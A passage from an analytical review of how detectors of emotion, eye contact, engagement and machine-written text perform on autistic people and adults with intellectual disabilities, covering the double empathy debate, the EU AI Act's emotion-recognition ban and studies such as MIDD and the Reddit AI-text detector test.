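Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, showed 81 members of the public videos of people describing emotional events from their own lives. Viewers continuously rated how strongly the narrator was feeling, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. The average correlation for happy stories was 0.87 with non-autistic narrators and 0.78 with autistic ones. For sad stories it was 0.91 and 0.86. The correlations did not differ significantly for anger or fear, and viewers named the emotion equally well for both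 kinds of narrator. But the videos featured only two autistic and two non-autistic people, so the differences may come from those individuals.

*Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (Rum, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) used ten storytellers and 235 raters, 141 of them autistic. It found no overall difference in accuracy between autistic and non-autistic raters, or between ratings of autistic and non-autistic storytellers. Autistic raters may have done relatively better with autistic storytellers, but the effect was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059).

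In *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026), 106 adults watched conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person and guessed what each was thinking at certain moments. Autistic participants were less accurate overall and were no better at guessing the thoughts of other autistic people.

| Study | Source of the right answer | Were autistic people harder to read? | Did autistic observers read them better than others did? |
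|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues | The emotion each person was asked to pose | Yes, slightly | No |
| Cheang and colleagues | Narrators' own ratings | For the strength of happiness and sadness | Not tested |
| Rum and colleagues | Storytellers' own ratings | No | Perhaps slightly |
| *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* | Thoughts that people reported having | Observers found it harder but were not clearly less accurate | No |

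The best-known experiment supporting the theory has not replicated. In 2020, Crompton and others had 72 people pass a story along chains of eight, and found that mixed chains lost more of the story than chains of only autistic or only non-autistic people. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites and found no such difference. They suggest that a more varied sample and differences in method may explain the new result.

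Critics also object to the theory itself. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that researchers have defined the theory poorly and confused it with other concepts, which makes it hard to derive testable predictions. They warn against applying it in clinics and other practical settings until the research is stronger. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that it is an urgently needed alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research.

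The argument about labels depends only on the first prediction, that non-autistic people misread autistic people. The evidence for this is mixed, and the effects are mostly small. The evidence for the second prediction is weaker, but that prediction matters mainly for whether autistic annotators would produce better labels.

These experiments may also understate the problem for vaguer labels, such as "engaged" or "confident". In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students rated videos of pairs getting to know each other. They tended to rate non-autistic people and their conversations most favourably. Developers could easily use such impressions as labels, even though there is no right answer to check them against. Rizvi and colleagues cite a warning that hiring software may judge autistic candidates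 by neurotypical standards, for example by treating a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence.

### Whether faces reveal emotions at all

Some psychologists think that labels for emotion are unreliable for everyone. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that particular facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It examined how reliably each expression accompanies its emotion (similar to a detector's sensitivity), how specific the expression is to that emotion, and whether the link holds across populations.

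"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered", a 2019 review, reports that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary substantially across cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. The same movement can also have different meanings. For example, someone may scowl because they are concentrating. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, told The Verge in 2019 that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. At that rate, a detector that relied on scowls alone would miss more than 70% of cases of anger.

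Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that looking for one fixed expression for each of six emotions is too narrow a test because faces, voices and bodies together convey many more emotions, in more complex patterns. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations across the world.

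Barrett objected that the network had learned from human raters, all English speakers in India. The study therefore showed where such raters would perceive an expression, not what the people in the videos felt. This is the objection about gaze labels applied to people in general. Even if Cowen and colleagues are right about the worldwide pattern, the labels could still be inaccurate for autistic people, whose expressions may differ from the average.

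### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU AI Act gives this scepticism legal force. It prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Recital 44 justifies the ban by listing limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of these systems. Barrett and colleagues used much the same criteria. The recital also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education. The ban makes no exception for accurate systems, so a developer could not avoid it by publishing equally good results for every group.

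The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or movements, so software that looks for emotion in the wording of an email falls outside it. Recital 18 also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. In other settings, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. The medical exception could also allow tools meant for autistic people, for instance in therapy, and their labels may be just as doubtful.

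Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban prohibits schools from using emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention, a use close to the disengagement detector. The ban does not cover eye-tracking software that only records where a student looks during an online exam, because it infers no emotion. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation.

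### Labels that are matters of fact

Many labels do not depend on an annotator's opinion, and this is the strongest reply to the argument about labels. Researchers who ask people to look at a marked point on a screen know where that point was. They also know which essays were written under supervision and which were generated by a language model if they collected both kinds themselves. A detector may still work less well for autistic people, but with labels like these, reporting results by group would reveal it if the sample of autistic people was large and representative enough.

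The table sorts some common detectors by where their labels can come from.

| What the detector infers | Source of the label | Could neurotypical norms distort the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine authorship | Record of how the text was produced | No |
| Gaze direction | Target the person was told to look at | No, if the person followed the instruction |
| Pauses between speakers | Timing of the recording | No |
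| Lying in a laboratory | Instruction to lie or tell the truth | No, though such lies may differ from real ones |
| Eye contact | Annotators watching a video | Somewhat, in unclear cases |
| Disengagement | Quiz about the lesson | Somewhat, if the quiz format suits one group better |
| Disengagement | Annotators watching a video | Yes |
| Emotion | Annotators looking at a face | Yes |
| Confidence in a job interview | Interviewers' ratings | Yes |

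The same detector can appear in more than one row, so a school would need to know how the developer obtained the labels as well as what the detector is supposed to measure. Some factual labels also record something other than what users care about. Brewer and colleagues knew which emotion each person had tried to pose, but a picture of posed anger need not resemble the face of someone who is angry.

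Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct label. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* found that pairs of autistic people left longer pauses between turns, and warns against confusing differences in behaviour with difficulties in communication. Even if a detector timed those pauses perfectly, a teacher could mistake them for a sign that the conversation was going badly. A gaze detector might be 99% accurate for both autistic and neurotypical learners when tested against known targets. If the school then treated looking away as inattention, it would misjudge the autistic learners who look away to listen, and the table of results by group would not show this.

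## An eye-contact detector tested on people with disabilities

Eye contact is a good test of these views, because its labels depend less on opinion than labels for emotion or engagement. Huang and colleagues took a detector built on conversations between university students and ran it on conversations between adults with IDD. Its accuracy was 82% on the students and 64% on the adults with IDD. Huang and colleagues conclude that directly transferring such models from neurotypical people to people with IDD has limits. But the two sets of recordings differ in many ways besides the people in them.

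### The two datasets

The new dataset, MIDD (Multi-party Interaction with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities), covers six conversations among 13 Italian adults aged 23 to 51. Their conditions include moderate to severe intellectual disability, Down syndrome and autism. Five conversations had four participants and one had five, and many people took part in more than one. An educator from a daycare centre led each conversation for about 20 minutes, on topics such as Christmas and friends.

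The researchers cut the videos into ten-second segments and labelled the last frame of each to show whether the person was making eye contact with someone to the left, in front or to the right, or with nobody ("none"). This produced 2,962 samples. A second annotator labelled part of the data independently and agreed with the first 82% of the time. But two-thirds of the samples are "none", so two annotators who assigned labels at random, in the dataset's overall proportions, would agree 48% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, would be about 0.65.

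Huang and colleagues copied the format of MultiMediate, a series of public competitions in analysing group conversations, so that they could compare the two sets of recordings. For MultiMediate's recordings, described in *MPIIGroupInteraction*, the organisers recruited 78 people on a German university campus, put them in groups of three or four strangers, and let each group choose the topic its members disagreed about most. The experimenter then left the room. Each person took part once, in a quiet office with eight cameras, whereas MIDD used four webcams.

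| | MIDD | MultiMediate |
|---|---|---|
| Samples labelled "none" | 66.6% | 34.7% |
| Speakers who are making eye contact | 35% | 64% |
| Samples in which a participant is speaking | 62% | 92% |
| Speaking turns in which a listener looks at the speaker | 53% | 48% |
| Inequality of speaking time (Gini coefficient, 0 = equal) | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Images | Darker, more variable | Brighter, more uniform |

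The gap in "none" labels is too large to be chance, even allowing for the many samples from each person. The difference between listeners is not statistically significant, and it may also reflect group size, since MIDD's groups had more listeners on average and so more chances that one of them was looking. There is no sign that the adults with IDD paid less attention to whoever was speaking.

The educator may account for part of the gap in eye contact. Müller, Dietz and colleagues define eye contact in *MultiMediate* as looking at another participant's face, and the students had nobody else in the room to look at. In MIDD, people could also look at the educator, and Huang and colleagues mention that looks at non-participants were hard to label. If the annotators kept to MultiMediate's definition, they would have labelled a man who looked at the educator while answering her question as making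 no eye contact. If the educator did much of the talking, that would also explain why participants spoke in fewer samples.

The differences in behaviour in the table are all in how often people do something. For an eye-contact detector, a higher share of "none" is label shift. Presentation shift would mean that eye contact itself looks different, for instance when someone looks at a neighbour from the corner of the eye without turning their head. That may well happen, but these comparisons do not measure it.

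### How accuracy hides the collapse

FSFNet, the detector that lost 18 points, takes a cropped image of the face and outputs a probability for each of the four labels. Ma, He and colleagues designed it in *Less is More* to ignore parts of the image that carry little information, such as hair or a hand in front of the mouth.

Huang and colleagues also tested two simpler classifiers, a support vector classifier (SVC) and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Both use numbers describing the direction of the eyes, the position of the head and who is speaking. They then combined FSFNet with each simpler classifier by taking a weighted average of the two outputs.

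The MIDD results come from a held-out test session of 610 samples. The last row assumes that this session had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

| | MultiMediate validation: accuracy | MultiMediate validation: macro-F1 | MIDD test: accuracy | MIDD test: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSFNet | 82% | – | 64% | 0.53 |
| SVC | 57% | 0.60 | 60% | 0.29 |
| XGBoost | 62% | 0.64 | 62% | 0.30 |
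| FSFNet and SVC | – | – | 67% | 0.54 |
| FSFNet and XGBoost | – | – | 70% | 0.55 |
| Always "none" | 33% | 0.12 | 67% | 0.20 |

SVC was slightly more accurate on adults with IDD than on students, and XGBoost was equally accurate on both groups, but macro-F1 halved for both classifiers. The comparison is not exact because the MIDD versions used different training data and features. Both classifiers largely failed to recognise eye contact in the adults with IDD, and their accuracy held up because "none" is almost twice as common in MIDD. XGBoost correctly identified 91% of the "none" samples but only 62% of all samples, so "none" can't have made up more than about 68% of the test session, which is consistent with the assumption in the last row.

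FSFNet is also no more accurate than a program that always answers "none". But its macro-F1 is 0.53, compared with 0.20 for that program, so it still recognised a good deal of eye contact. FSFNet and SVC differ by only four points in accuracy and 0.24 in macro-F1. The best combination is 70% accurate, about three points better than always answering "none".

MultiMediate still ranked eye-contact detectors by plain accuracy in 2026, although it used a macro-averaged measure for another task to counter class imbalance. Accuracy is less misleading on MultiMediate's own recordings, where a detector that always answers "none" scores 33% on the validation set and 26% on the test set. A developer who used accuracy on MIDD could pick a detector that hardly ever finds eye contact.

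The same problem is more extreme in data on autistic children. In *Toward Gaze Target Detection in Young Autistic Children*, Deng, Kosloski and colleagues (2025) labelled 16,582 video frames from play sessions. The children were looking at an adult's face in only 6.6% of them. A detector trained on neurotypical children found 80% of these looks in the test set, but only 44% of the looks it reported were real. These rates imply 165 correct reports and 212 false ones. The detector's accuracy would have been about 92%, while a program that never reported a look at a face would have scored 94%.

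After training on autistic children, the same detector made 44 false reports and 151 correct ones. Deng and colleagues tested it on children who were not in the training data, so this is good evidence that training on data from the target population helps. The reason it helps is unclear, because the new training data matched the test data in setting and base rate as well as in the children's diagnosis.

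### How much the class mix could explain

Label shift can change accuracy by itself, as it did for version 1 of the disengagement detector. Suppose, purely for illustration, that FSFNet correctly labels 70% of "none" samples and 88% of eye-contact samples. Its accuracy is then

MultiMediate's mix: 0.347 × 70% + 0.653 × 88% = 82%

MIDD's mix: 0.666 × 70% + 0.334 × 88% = 76%

On these assumptions, the class mix accounts for six of the 18 points, and something else has to explain the other 12. But other pairs of values also give 82% on MultiMediate, and they lead to very different results on MIDD:

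| Assumed recall for "none" | Assumed recall for eye contact | Accuracy with MultiMediate's mix | Accuracy with MIDD's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 100% | 82% | 65% |
| 70% | 88% | 82% | 76% |
| 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 75% | 82% | 88% |

Even in the top row, the most extreme case possible, accuracy falls only to 65%, so the class mix cannot quite explain the whole drop. In the bottom row, the new mix should have raised accuracy, and the other causes would have to account for 24 points.

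### Other causes besides the people

Detectors normally score somewhat lower on new groups. Ma and colleagues report that FSFNet fell from 82% in validation to 79% on unseen groups of students. *Data Augmentation for Human Behavior Analysis in Multi-Person Conversations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists similar drops for other detectors: 81% to 78% for its own, 76% to 71% for an earlier network, and 64% to 58% for the organisers' baseline. Developers choose the version of a model that does best in validation, which makes the validation score slightly too high, so 79% is a fairer starting point for FSFNet.

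The test session was also a poor match for FSFNet. It contained the conversation between five people, in which everyone had four others to look at, but FSFNet can output only three directions. Huang and colleagues merged the labels to fit and acknowledge that "right" could then refer to either of two people. Merging the labels can affect only the eye-contact samples, but if it made a quarter of them impossible for FSFNet to classify correctly, accuracy would fall by about seven points.

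These effects can be added to the illustration with recall of 70% and 88%:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FSFNet on MultiMediate's validation data | 82% |
| With MIDD's class mix | 76% |
| After the usual loss on new groups | 73% |
| After merging the labels | 66% |
| Observed in the MIDD test session | 64% |

That would leave two points for lighting, camera angle and the participants' behaviour together. Recall of 95% and 75% would leave about 15 points. Both calculations fit the published accuracy, so the 64% is little help in working out how much of the loss comes from the participants.

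The lighting was worse in MIDD, and Ma and colleagues name low contrast as a known difficulty for eye-contact detection. They also left out 13 of their 1,848 test samples because the software found no face, whereas Huang and colleagues kept such samples as black images, on which a detector can only guess. Keeping them shows more accurately how the system would work in practice, but it makes the comparison with MultiMediate less fair.

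Better training may not fix the lighting problem. Li, Guo and colleagues trained their detector on images with randomly altered lighting and gained less than one percentage point in validation. The validation images came from MultiMediate and were well lit, so the gain on MIDD might be larger. Image quality also depends partly on the participants, some of whom covered their faces.

Seating also affects accuracy. Müller and colleagues found that a classifier using only eye direction was 48% accurate when they trained a separate model for each seat and 43% when they trained one for all seats. In MIDD, versions of SVC and XGBoost that used head position did best in validation, with accuracy of up to 70%, but predicted "none" almost every time in the test session. SVC's macro-F1 fell as low as 0.20, the score for always predicting "none". The validation samples also came from adults with IDD,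 but from different sessions, so disability can't explain this collapse.

Another reason the results for SVC and XGBoost are weak evidence about transfer is that Huang and colleagues trained both on a combined set of 8,058 samples, 1,882 of which came from MIDD. Only FSFNet was trained without any data from people with IDD.

The test session is also small, with 610 samples, about as many as one 20-minute conversation among five people would produce. If samples from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, these are equivalent to about 47 independent samples. The margin of error on FSFNet's 64% is then about 14 points, only slightly less than the gap from 79%.

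Research on engagement detection suggests that a lower score on a new dataset may not be due to the people in it. *MultiMediate '24* (Müller, Dietz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams trained detectors on one-to-one conversations over a screen and tested them on face-to-face group discussions. The score measures agreement with human ratings, and 1 is perfect. On the group discussions, the organisers' baseline fell from 0.64 to 0.09, and the winning team's detector from 0.72 to 0.59. The study made no comparison with disabled people. In 2026 the competition added recordings of children, partly because engagement can look different in children and adults, as Funk (2026) notes in *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture*. These recordings show children playing with each other or with a robot, so the setting changes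 along with age.

### Whether retraining closed the gap

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned FSFNet by continuing its training on MIDD. They used cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest, and the model reached 82% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.71. Giving rare labels more weight raised macro-F1 to 0.74.

The original FSFNet scored 64% in the test session, and the fine-tuned version scored 82% on other samples. Because the samples differ, we can't tell from these figures whether data from people with IDD restored the 18 lost points. To measure the gain, the researchers would have to run both versions on the same samples.

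Cross-validation was also an easier test. The researchers split the data by sample, so segments of the same conversation could appear in both the training and test sets. The fine-tuned detector could learn that one woman in a certain seat rarely looks at anyone, which would help it classify her other segments but not a stranger's. The result does suggest that MIDD's images are not too dark to be useful. The 82% accuracy is close to the rate at which the two annotators agreed with each other.

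Huang and colleagues list many of these problems, including the poor lighting, the small number of participants and the class imbalance, but do not estimate how much each contributed to the drop in score. Their evidence supports testing a detector on people with IDD before using it with them, since FSFNet's score on students poorly predicted its score in the new setting. Their evidence that the participants' way of making eye contact caused the drop is much weaker.

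### How therapists read silence and repetitive movement

Huang and colleagues also held a 90-minute focus group with six therapists who had worked with adults with IDD. They asked the therapists how natural the group conversations were, what the educator contributed, how participants communicated, and what repetitive or non-verbal behaviour meant.

The therapists saw repetitive movements, often called stimming, as a way for people to regulate themselves or express something, rather than as a sign of disengagement. They also thought silence could be deliberate communication when it came with a look or a slight change of expression. Some participants used gestures, picture cards or touch to communicate, and some preferred to start an interaction by moving closer to someone.

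If the therapists are right, a system could correctly detect that someone is silent, rocking and not making eye contact, and still be wrong to treat them as disengaged. Huang and colleagues suggest that misread movements explain why engagement detectors make mistakes, but they did not test an engagement detector. The interpretation also comes from professionals, not from the participants, some of whom would need picture cards or other support to give their own account.

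The therapists said that educators guide turn-taking with their gaze and posture, and that without this support several participants seemed anxious, withdrawn or unsure when to speak. If participants watched the educator for these cues, some of the "none" labels may have been given to people who were following the conversation closely.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could do part of the work with existing recordings. They could report FSFNet's recall for each label on both datasets, which would replace the assumed values in the illustration and show how much the class mix contributed. They could darken MultiMediate's images to match MIDD's and measure how much accuracy FSFNet loses on the same students. They could drop the five-person conversation and test the original FSFNet on the other five conversations, since it has not trained on any of them.

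MIDD's measurements of eye direction and head position are public, so anyone could also look for presentation shift. For example, the measurements should show whether the adults with IDD turn their heads less than people in the other dataset when they make eye contact with someone on their left. But differences in seating and camera angle could produce a similar pattern, so a firm answer would require new recordings.

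The new study would record adults with and without IDD, of similar age and speaking the same language, in the same room with the same cameras and lighting. All groups would have four people. Both kinds of group would hold some conversations with an educator and some without, and the labels would include "looking at the educator". The researchers would periodically ask participants to look at a particular person's face, so that some labels would not depend on annotators.

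| Comparison | Cause it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Neurotypical adults in the new room and MultiMediate's students | Room, cameras and seating, if the adults otherwise behave like the students |
| Conversations with and without an educator | Format of the conversation |
| Requested looks and the annotators' labels for them | Labelling errors |
| Adults with and without IDD in the same room, label by label | The way people make eye contact |

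The last comparison is a simple controlled evaluation, with the true label as the control variable. It would need far more than 13 people. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70% would require about 290 independent samples of eye contact from each group. If samples from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each participant can contribute the equivalent of at most ten independent samples, so each group would need at least 30 people, none of whom could appear in the training data.

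## Whether other detectors show the same loss

The eye-contact detector was 18 percentage points less accurate on adults with IDD than on students, but the room, the class balance and the conversation format also differed. Researchers have also tested detectors of machine-written text, emotion and movement on autistic people or people with related conditions, and several did badly. But only the text study ran the same detector on both likely-autistic and other people in a similar setting, and it found a gap of about half a percentage point.

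Detectors used on autistic people are easy to confuse with detectors of autism, such as a program that scores a screening questionnaire. For a detector of autism, the diagnosis is the label *Y*, not the group *A*, so dividing its results by diagnosis gives its sensitivity and specificity. Its developers also had to include autistic people in the training data, so training only on neurotypical people can't explain its failures in a new setting.

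### Text by autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have reported that AI-text detectors, and sometimes other people, mistake their writing for a language model's. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this on 59,947 Reddit posts. They compared "likely-autistic" posts from 13 forums about autism with posts from 12 general forums where people also write long first-person accounts. They kept one post per author and dropped posts under 1,000 characters. From the general group, they also removed posts that mentioned autism or whose authors appeared in the autism forums.

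They then ran every post through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise the output of GPT-2, an early language model.

| | Likely-autistic posts flagged | General posts flagged | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59,947 posts | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.42) |
| 33,216 longer posts, cut to 300 words | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 (1.24 to 1.81) |

The regressions behind the odds ratios control for features such as sentence length and word predictability, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. In the second test, Chambers and Kelley cut every post to the same length, because the likely-autistic posts were shorter on average and the detector flagged short posts more often. This did not remove the gap.

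The gap is statistically significant but small, at four or five extra false flags per 1,000 posts, and specificity is above 98% in both groups. But if each flag were independent, a student who handed in 20 pieces of work would have a 32% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1.9%, and a 26% chance at 1.5%.

Chambers and Kelley suspect that the real gap is larger, because they had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. Some authors in the autism forums are not autistic, and some in the general forums are. Suppose that 60% of the first group and 10% of the second were autistic. If autistic authors had one rate of false flags and everyone else another, the observed gap would be only half the real one:

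observed gap = (0.60 − 0.10) × real gap

The real gap would then be 0.8 points for the full posts and one point for the shortened ones. Misclassified authors could therefore make the measured gap about half the real one, but they probably couldn't conceal a gap of 18 points.

Topic is a more serious confound, because people in autism forums write about different things. They may also differ in age or in how well they know English. Some posts date from as late as 2024, so a few may really be machine-written. Posts from 2020 onwards were no more likely to be flagged than older ones, which counts slightly against that explanation. However, a detector built for GPT-2 might not recognise text from newer models.

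If nearly all the posts are human-written, a difference in base rates can't explain the gap. Presentation shift is the most likely type, because people in both groups wrote their own posts but the detector scored the likely-autistic group's writing as slightly more machine-like. The reason for this is unclear. Detectors often treat predictable wording and uniform sentence lengths as signs of machine writing, yet the likely-autistic posts were, if anything, slightly less predictable and more varied in sentence length.

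When Chambers and Kelley tried another free tool, it gave the same scores as the OpenAI detector to two decimal places, so some websites may be running the OpenAI model under another name. Few schools would knowingly choose a detector from 2019, but some could be using one without realising it.

### Non-native writers and the type of text

Weixin Liang and others found a much larger gap in 2023, when they tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English-language exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026).

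Liang and others blamed limited vocabulary, which makes each word easier to predict. When they asked ChatGPT to make the wording of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, in which ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays and the detectors flagged them more often. The two groups of writers differed in age and task, but these experiments changed the wording of the same essays, so they are good evidence that the detectors were responding to word choice.

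The result did not hold for Czech. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 essays by non-native speakers with 450 by Czech schoolchildren and found no systematic bias in three types of detector. The simplest, based on word frequencies, wrongly flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Non-native writing was also less predictable than native, the opposite of the English result. They explain that a small vocabulary makes text more predictable while grammatical errors make it less so, and that errors have the larger effect in Czech because its word endings are more complex.

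The type of text made far more difference than the type of writer. The same word-frequency detector, trained on newspapers, magazines and books, flagged 80% of thesis abstracts published in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, found something similar in English. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. They also tested the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected, so each comparison kept the author and content the same. These are five of the 13:

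| Detector | False positives, original | False positives, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, 2019) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing more than halved the rate for MAGE but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT. If detectors simply penalised non-native English, editing should have lowered the rate for all of them. Some of the rates near 100% may reflect a badly placed threshold, because Park and colleagues used each detector as supplied. One of the three authors works for the editing company, though the results do not obviously favour its services.

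The RoBERTa row is the most useful for interpreting the Reddit study because it refers to OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. That detector flagged fewer than 2% of Reddit posts but 93% of these manuscripts, and editing by a native speaker made almost no difference. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Jabarian and Imas found that an open-source detector of the same kind mislabelled 30% to 69% of human texts. Since error rates vary this much, a modest difference in subject or tone could explain a half-point gap between two sets of forums.

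### What newer text detectors get wrong

Commercial AI-text detectors now wrongly flag far fewer human-written passages. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages written by people before ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

The gap for non-native writers has also shrunk, at least in one large dataset. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used GPTZero to analyse 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence that its false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for people who had submitted English test scores. By the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay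 from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. A difference in how often the two groups used AI is a better explanation than bias, because the detector had performed similarly on both groups before ChatGPT. Without the earlier essays, an evaluator might have mistaken the difference for bias.

None of these tests of newer detectors reported results for autistic writers, and a low overall rate of flagging human writing can hide a high rate for a small group. If autistic people write one in every 127 texts, a detector that flags 0.1% of all human writing could in principle flag up to 12.7% of theirs. Epoch AI's passages came from 99 well-known authors, and a random sample of 99 people would include, on average, fewer than one autistic person.

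A university could test this inexpensively with old essays. It could ask autistic graduates for coursework they wrote before November 2022, collect their classmates' work on the same assignments so that the topics match, and run both sets through a current detector. Any essay flagged as AI-written would be a false positive. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of about 1% and 2% would take roughly 2,300 independent texts from each group, so the study would probably need several universities.

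Future essays will be harder to use, because some writers now change their style to avoid being flagged. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, who stopped using em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas after detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. An autistic student who did the same might avoid a flag that their usual writing would trigger.

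### Emotion in autistic children's faces

Facial emotion detectors are mostly trained on neurotypical adults. The European project EMBOA recorded autistic children aged up to 12 while they played with Kaspar, a humanoid robot, in Poland, Turkey and North Macedonia. The 99 usable recordings total about 17 hours. Kiejdo, Depka Prądzinska and Zawadzka (2025), in *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals*, used these recordings to test FaceReader, a commercial program that detects emotion from video, alongside models they trained on signals from the children's wristbands.

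The test covered six emotions. Because "happy" was much more common than the others, Kiejdo and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall for each emotion. A program that always gave the same answer would score 0.17.

| Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Face (FaceReader) | 40% | 0.18 |
| Heart rate | 49% | 0.16 |
| Skin temperature | 51% | 0.26 |
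| Skin conductance (sweating) | 71% | 0.26 |
| All four combined | 68% | 0.64 |

FaceReader was therefore barely better than a program that ignored the face. Kiejdo and colleagues attribute this partly to the atypical expressions of autistic children, and note that other models have done much better on neurotypical adults. But those results come from different datasets, so age, setting and recording quality differ as well as diagnosis. The study had no comparison group of neurotypical children playing with Kaspar. Anyone's face would be hard to read when turned away to look at a robot, and in parts of the recordings the software could not find a face at all.

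The labels have problems too. Three students chose an emotion for each second, mostly from the child's face and movements, so they may have misread autistic expressions themselves. In one game, Kaspar displayed an emotion and asked the child to copy it, so some children labelled "sad" may have been enjoying themselves. When all three students disagreed, the researchers left that second out of the scoring, which removed some of the most ambiguous expressions and probably made every model look better.

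Combining the signals raised balanced accuracy from 0.26 for the best single signal to 0.64, while plain accuracy fell slightly. The combined model was tested on children who were not in its training data, which makes the improvement more credible, but its training also gave extra weight to rare emotions, so the extra sensors may not account for all of the improvement. The test set also contained very little of some emotions, and the published percentages are consistent with as little as 13 seconds of anger and three of disgust.

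Presentation shift is plausible, given the motion-capture evidence that autistic adults pose emotions differently, though the EMBOA results can't confirm it. Label shift may also have lowered FaceReader's plain accuracy, but it can't by itself explain a balanced accuracy close to chance.

### Movement in children who speak little

Shah and Johnson (2026), in *AXON*, say that action recognition systems are hard to build partly because of the shift from neurotypical to neurodiverse people. Most such systems learned from neurotypical people performing clear, deliberate actions. Shah and Johnson collected 2,721 short clips of 27 children aged 4 to 12, recorded at home over Zoom. Each child had one of three rare genetic syndromes and spoke little or not at all.

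The researchers watched each recording with the child's main caregiver, ten seconds at a time, and asked whether the child had communicated and how. The caregiver chose one of six labels, such as "gesture" or "vocalization". Using caregivers is a sensible way to address annotators misreading the people they label, since a caregiver may know that a particular lean or hand movement is a request. But it makes the labels hard to check, because nobody else knows the child as well.

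To protect the children's privacy, Shah and Johnson reduced each video to a moving skeleton of 25 joints, which also removed voices and faces. Vocalizations and facial expressions make up 37% of the clips, so a model has to guess these labels from body movement. Errors on these clips would be weak evidence about whether the children move differently from others, because the same model would probably struggle with neurotypical children too.

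The dataset includes no neurotypical children, so it can't be used on its own to measure a loss. A fair test would train a model on clips of neurotypical children, reduced to skeletons in the same way, and compare its recall in the two groups for gestures and body movements, which make up half of the dataset's clips. Presentation shift seems likely for children who communicate in such individual ways, but how much it lowers accuracy is unknown.

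### Autism classifiers moved to new settings

Voice classifiers can lose accuracy even when the speakers stay the same. Researchers have trained them to distinguish autistic from neurotypical children by pitch, pauses and other features of speech. These classifiers usually do better than chance on new children from the same study, but they do less well when the same children perform a different speaking task. Classifiers moved between Danish and American English have failed completely. Some earlier classifiers relied on background noise that happened to differ between the two groups' recordings.

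A drop in performance caused by a new task or microphone can therefore be mistaken for a failure on a new population. This weakens the evidence from EMBOA, where the task, microphone and population all changed at once.

#### A questionnaire model in Taiwan

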